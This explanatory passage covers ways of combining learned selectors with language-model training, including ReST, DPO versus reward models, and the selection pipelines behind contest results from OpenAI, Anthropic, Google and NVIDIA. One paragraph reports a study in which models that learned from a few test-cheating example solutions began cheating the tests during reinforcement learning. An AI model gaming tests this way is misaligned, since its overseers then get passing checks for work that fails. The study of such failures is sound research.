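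Reinforced self-training (ReST), which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, applies a similar idea to language models. The generator writes a large set of outputs, and a reward model scores them. The generator then trains on the outputs that score above a threshold, which rises each round. Several rounds can reuse the same outputs, so ReST takes less sampling than ordinary reinforcement learning, which needs fresh outputs as the generator changes.

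A closely related method trains a generator to imitate its own best-of-n choices. With n = 16 and perfect imitation, a single draft would be as good as the best of 16 from the original generator, and no reply would be more than 16 times as likely as before. This limit holds for only one round, because the best of 16 drafts from the new generator is equivalent to the best of 256 from the original, and a third round raises this to 4,096. If the true quality of the selector's choices peaks at about 150 drafts, the second round already passes that peak.

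Imitation can also pass on a rare exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the tests. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Filtering the examples by true quality instead of by their scores removed the cheating.

### Why learn a selector before training?

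A company can train its generator without a selector. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the generator directly on the overseer's comparisons, by making each preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Training on a selector's scores instead seems wasteful, because the selector contains no information that wasn't in the comparisons and may lose some that was.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compared training a generator directly on preference comparisons with first training a reward model on them and using it as a selector to train the generator. They proved that both methods produce the same generator under ideal conditions, including perfect optimization and a selector that can represent exactly the same preferences as the generator. But using a reward model worked better in their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts,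 which gave both methods the same starting model and comparisons. The generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO then trained the generator on the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, this raised the win rate by 10–12 percentage points over direct training, and the advantage hardly changed with the amount of data.

One explanation is that a selector is often simpler than a good generator, so it can be learned more reliably from the same comparisons. In a maze, for example, a selector only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a generator has to choose the right turn at every junction. Reinforcement learning then searches only among generators that score well under some simple selector, and there are far fewer of these than generators that could fit the comparisons.

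Several results support this. Reward models much smaller than the generator were about as good as full-sized ones at choosing the best of n summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage hardly helped, so the advantage didn't come from the extra training data. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage would vanish where judging is no simpler than writing. In their tests, the longer route added at most about one point for two-word summaries, which take little planning to write. It added nothing when the standard was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a summary's wording appears, in order, in one particular human-written summary.

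The second test's result could also be due to a poor selector, because the reward model wasn't given the human-written summary that served as the standard. The two-word result is better evidence, although summaries that short may leave any method little room for improvement. Swamy and colleagues say that, of the six hypotheses they considered, theirs has the least evidence against it.

### How deployed systems combine the two

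AI companies train their models by reinforcement learning and often sample several attempts as well. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that the model solved an average of 77.2% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt. Anthropic raised the score to 82.0% by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke the existing tests in the code, and using an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Selection removed about a fifth of the failures that remained after training.

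Other products build the parallel attempts into the model's reasoning. According to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app*, Deep Think generates many ideas at once and can revise or combine them before it answers. Google also says it used reinforcement learning to encourage the model to use this extra reasoning. In *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, Doshi (2025) describes the next version as exploring several hypotheses at once. Google doesn't explain in either announcement how the system reaches an answer, so it may or may not use a separate selector.

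*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. OpenAI entered o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. The system's generator, a version of the o1 model with further reinforcement learning on programming, wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Engineers designed a selection pipeline that ran these programs on test inputs written by the model, then grouped programs that gave identical outputs. The pipeline ranked the groups using a learned scoring model and the test results, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

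| System | Programs submitted per problem | Points (out of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, random choice | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi, selection pipeline | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi, no selection | 10,000 | 362 |
| o3, simple rule | 50 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. The contest counts the best submission for each part, so the score with 10,000 submissions serves as an oracle score. The pipeline achieved 28% of the possible gain from the random-choice score to the oracle score.

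The later model, o3, was trained with much more reinforcement learning and passed the gold threshold without the pipeline. It had learned to check its own work. When a program was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second one that was slow but simple and compared their outputs. OpenAI concluded that such techniques made the hand-built pipeline unnecessary.

OpenAI still selected among o3's outputs, sampling 1,024 programs per problem and submitting the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. OpenAI doesn't report how o3 would have scored with 50 random programs or with the old pipeline. Since o3 was also a stronger generator, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from its self-checking.

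The effect of each step is clearer on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The original o1 had a rating of 1673, and the extra reinforcement learning on programming raised it to 1807. Rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full pipeline raised it to 2214. For this model, the simple filter added about twice as many points as the extra training. The o3 model later reached 2724.

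Other developers still build selection pipelines. At NVIDIA, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used one to reach the gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, as they report in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. Like o1-ioi, their system groups many programs by behavior, ranks the groups and submits from them in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) combines reinforcement learning, with rewards determined by running the code, and a procedure that generates and refines programs over several rounds during the contest.
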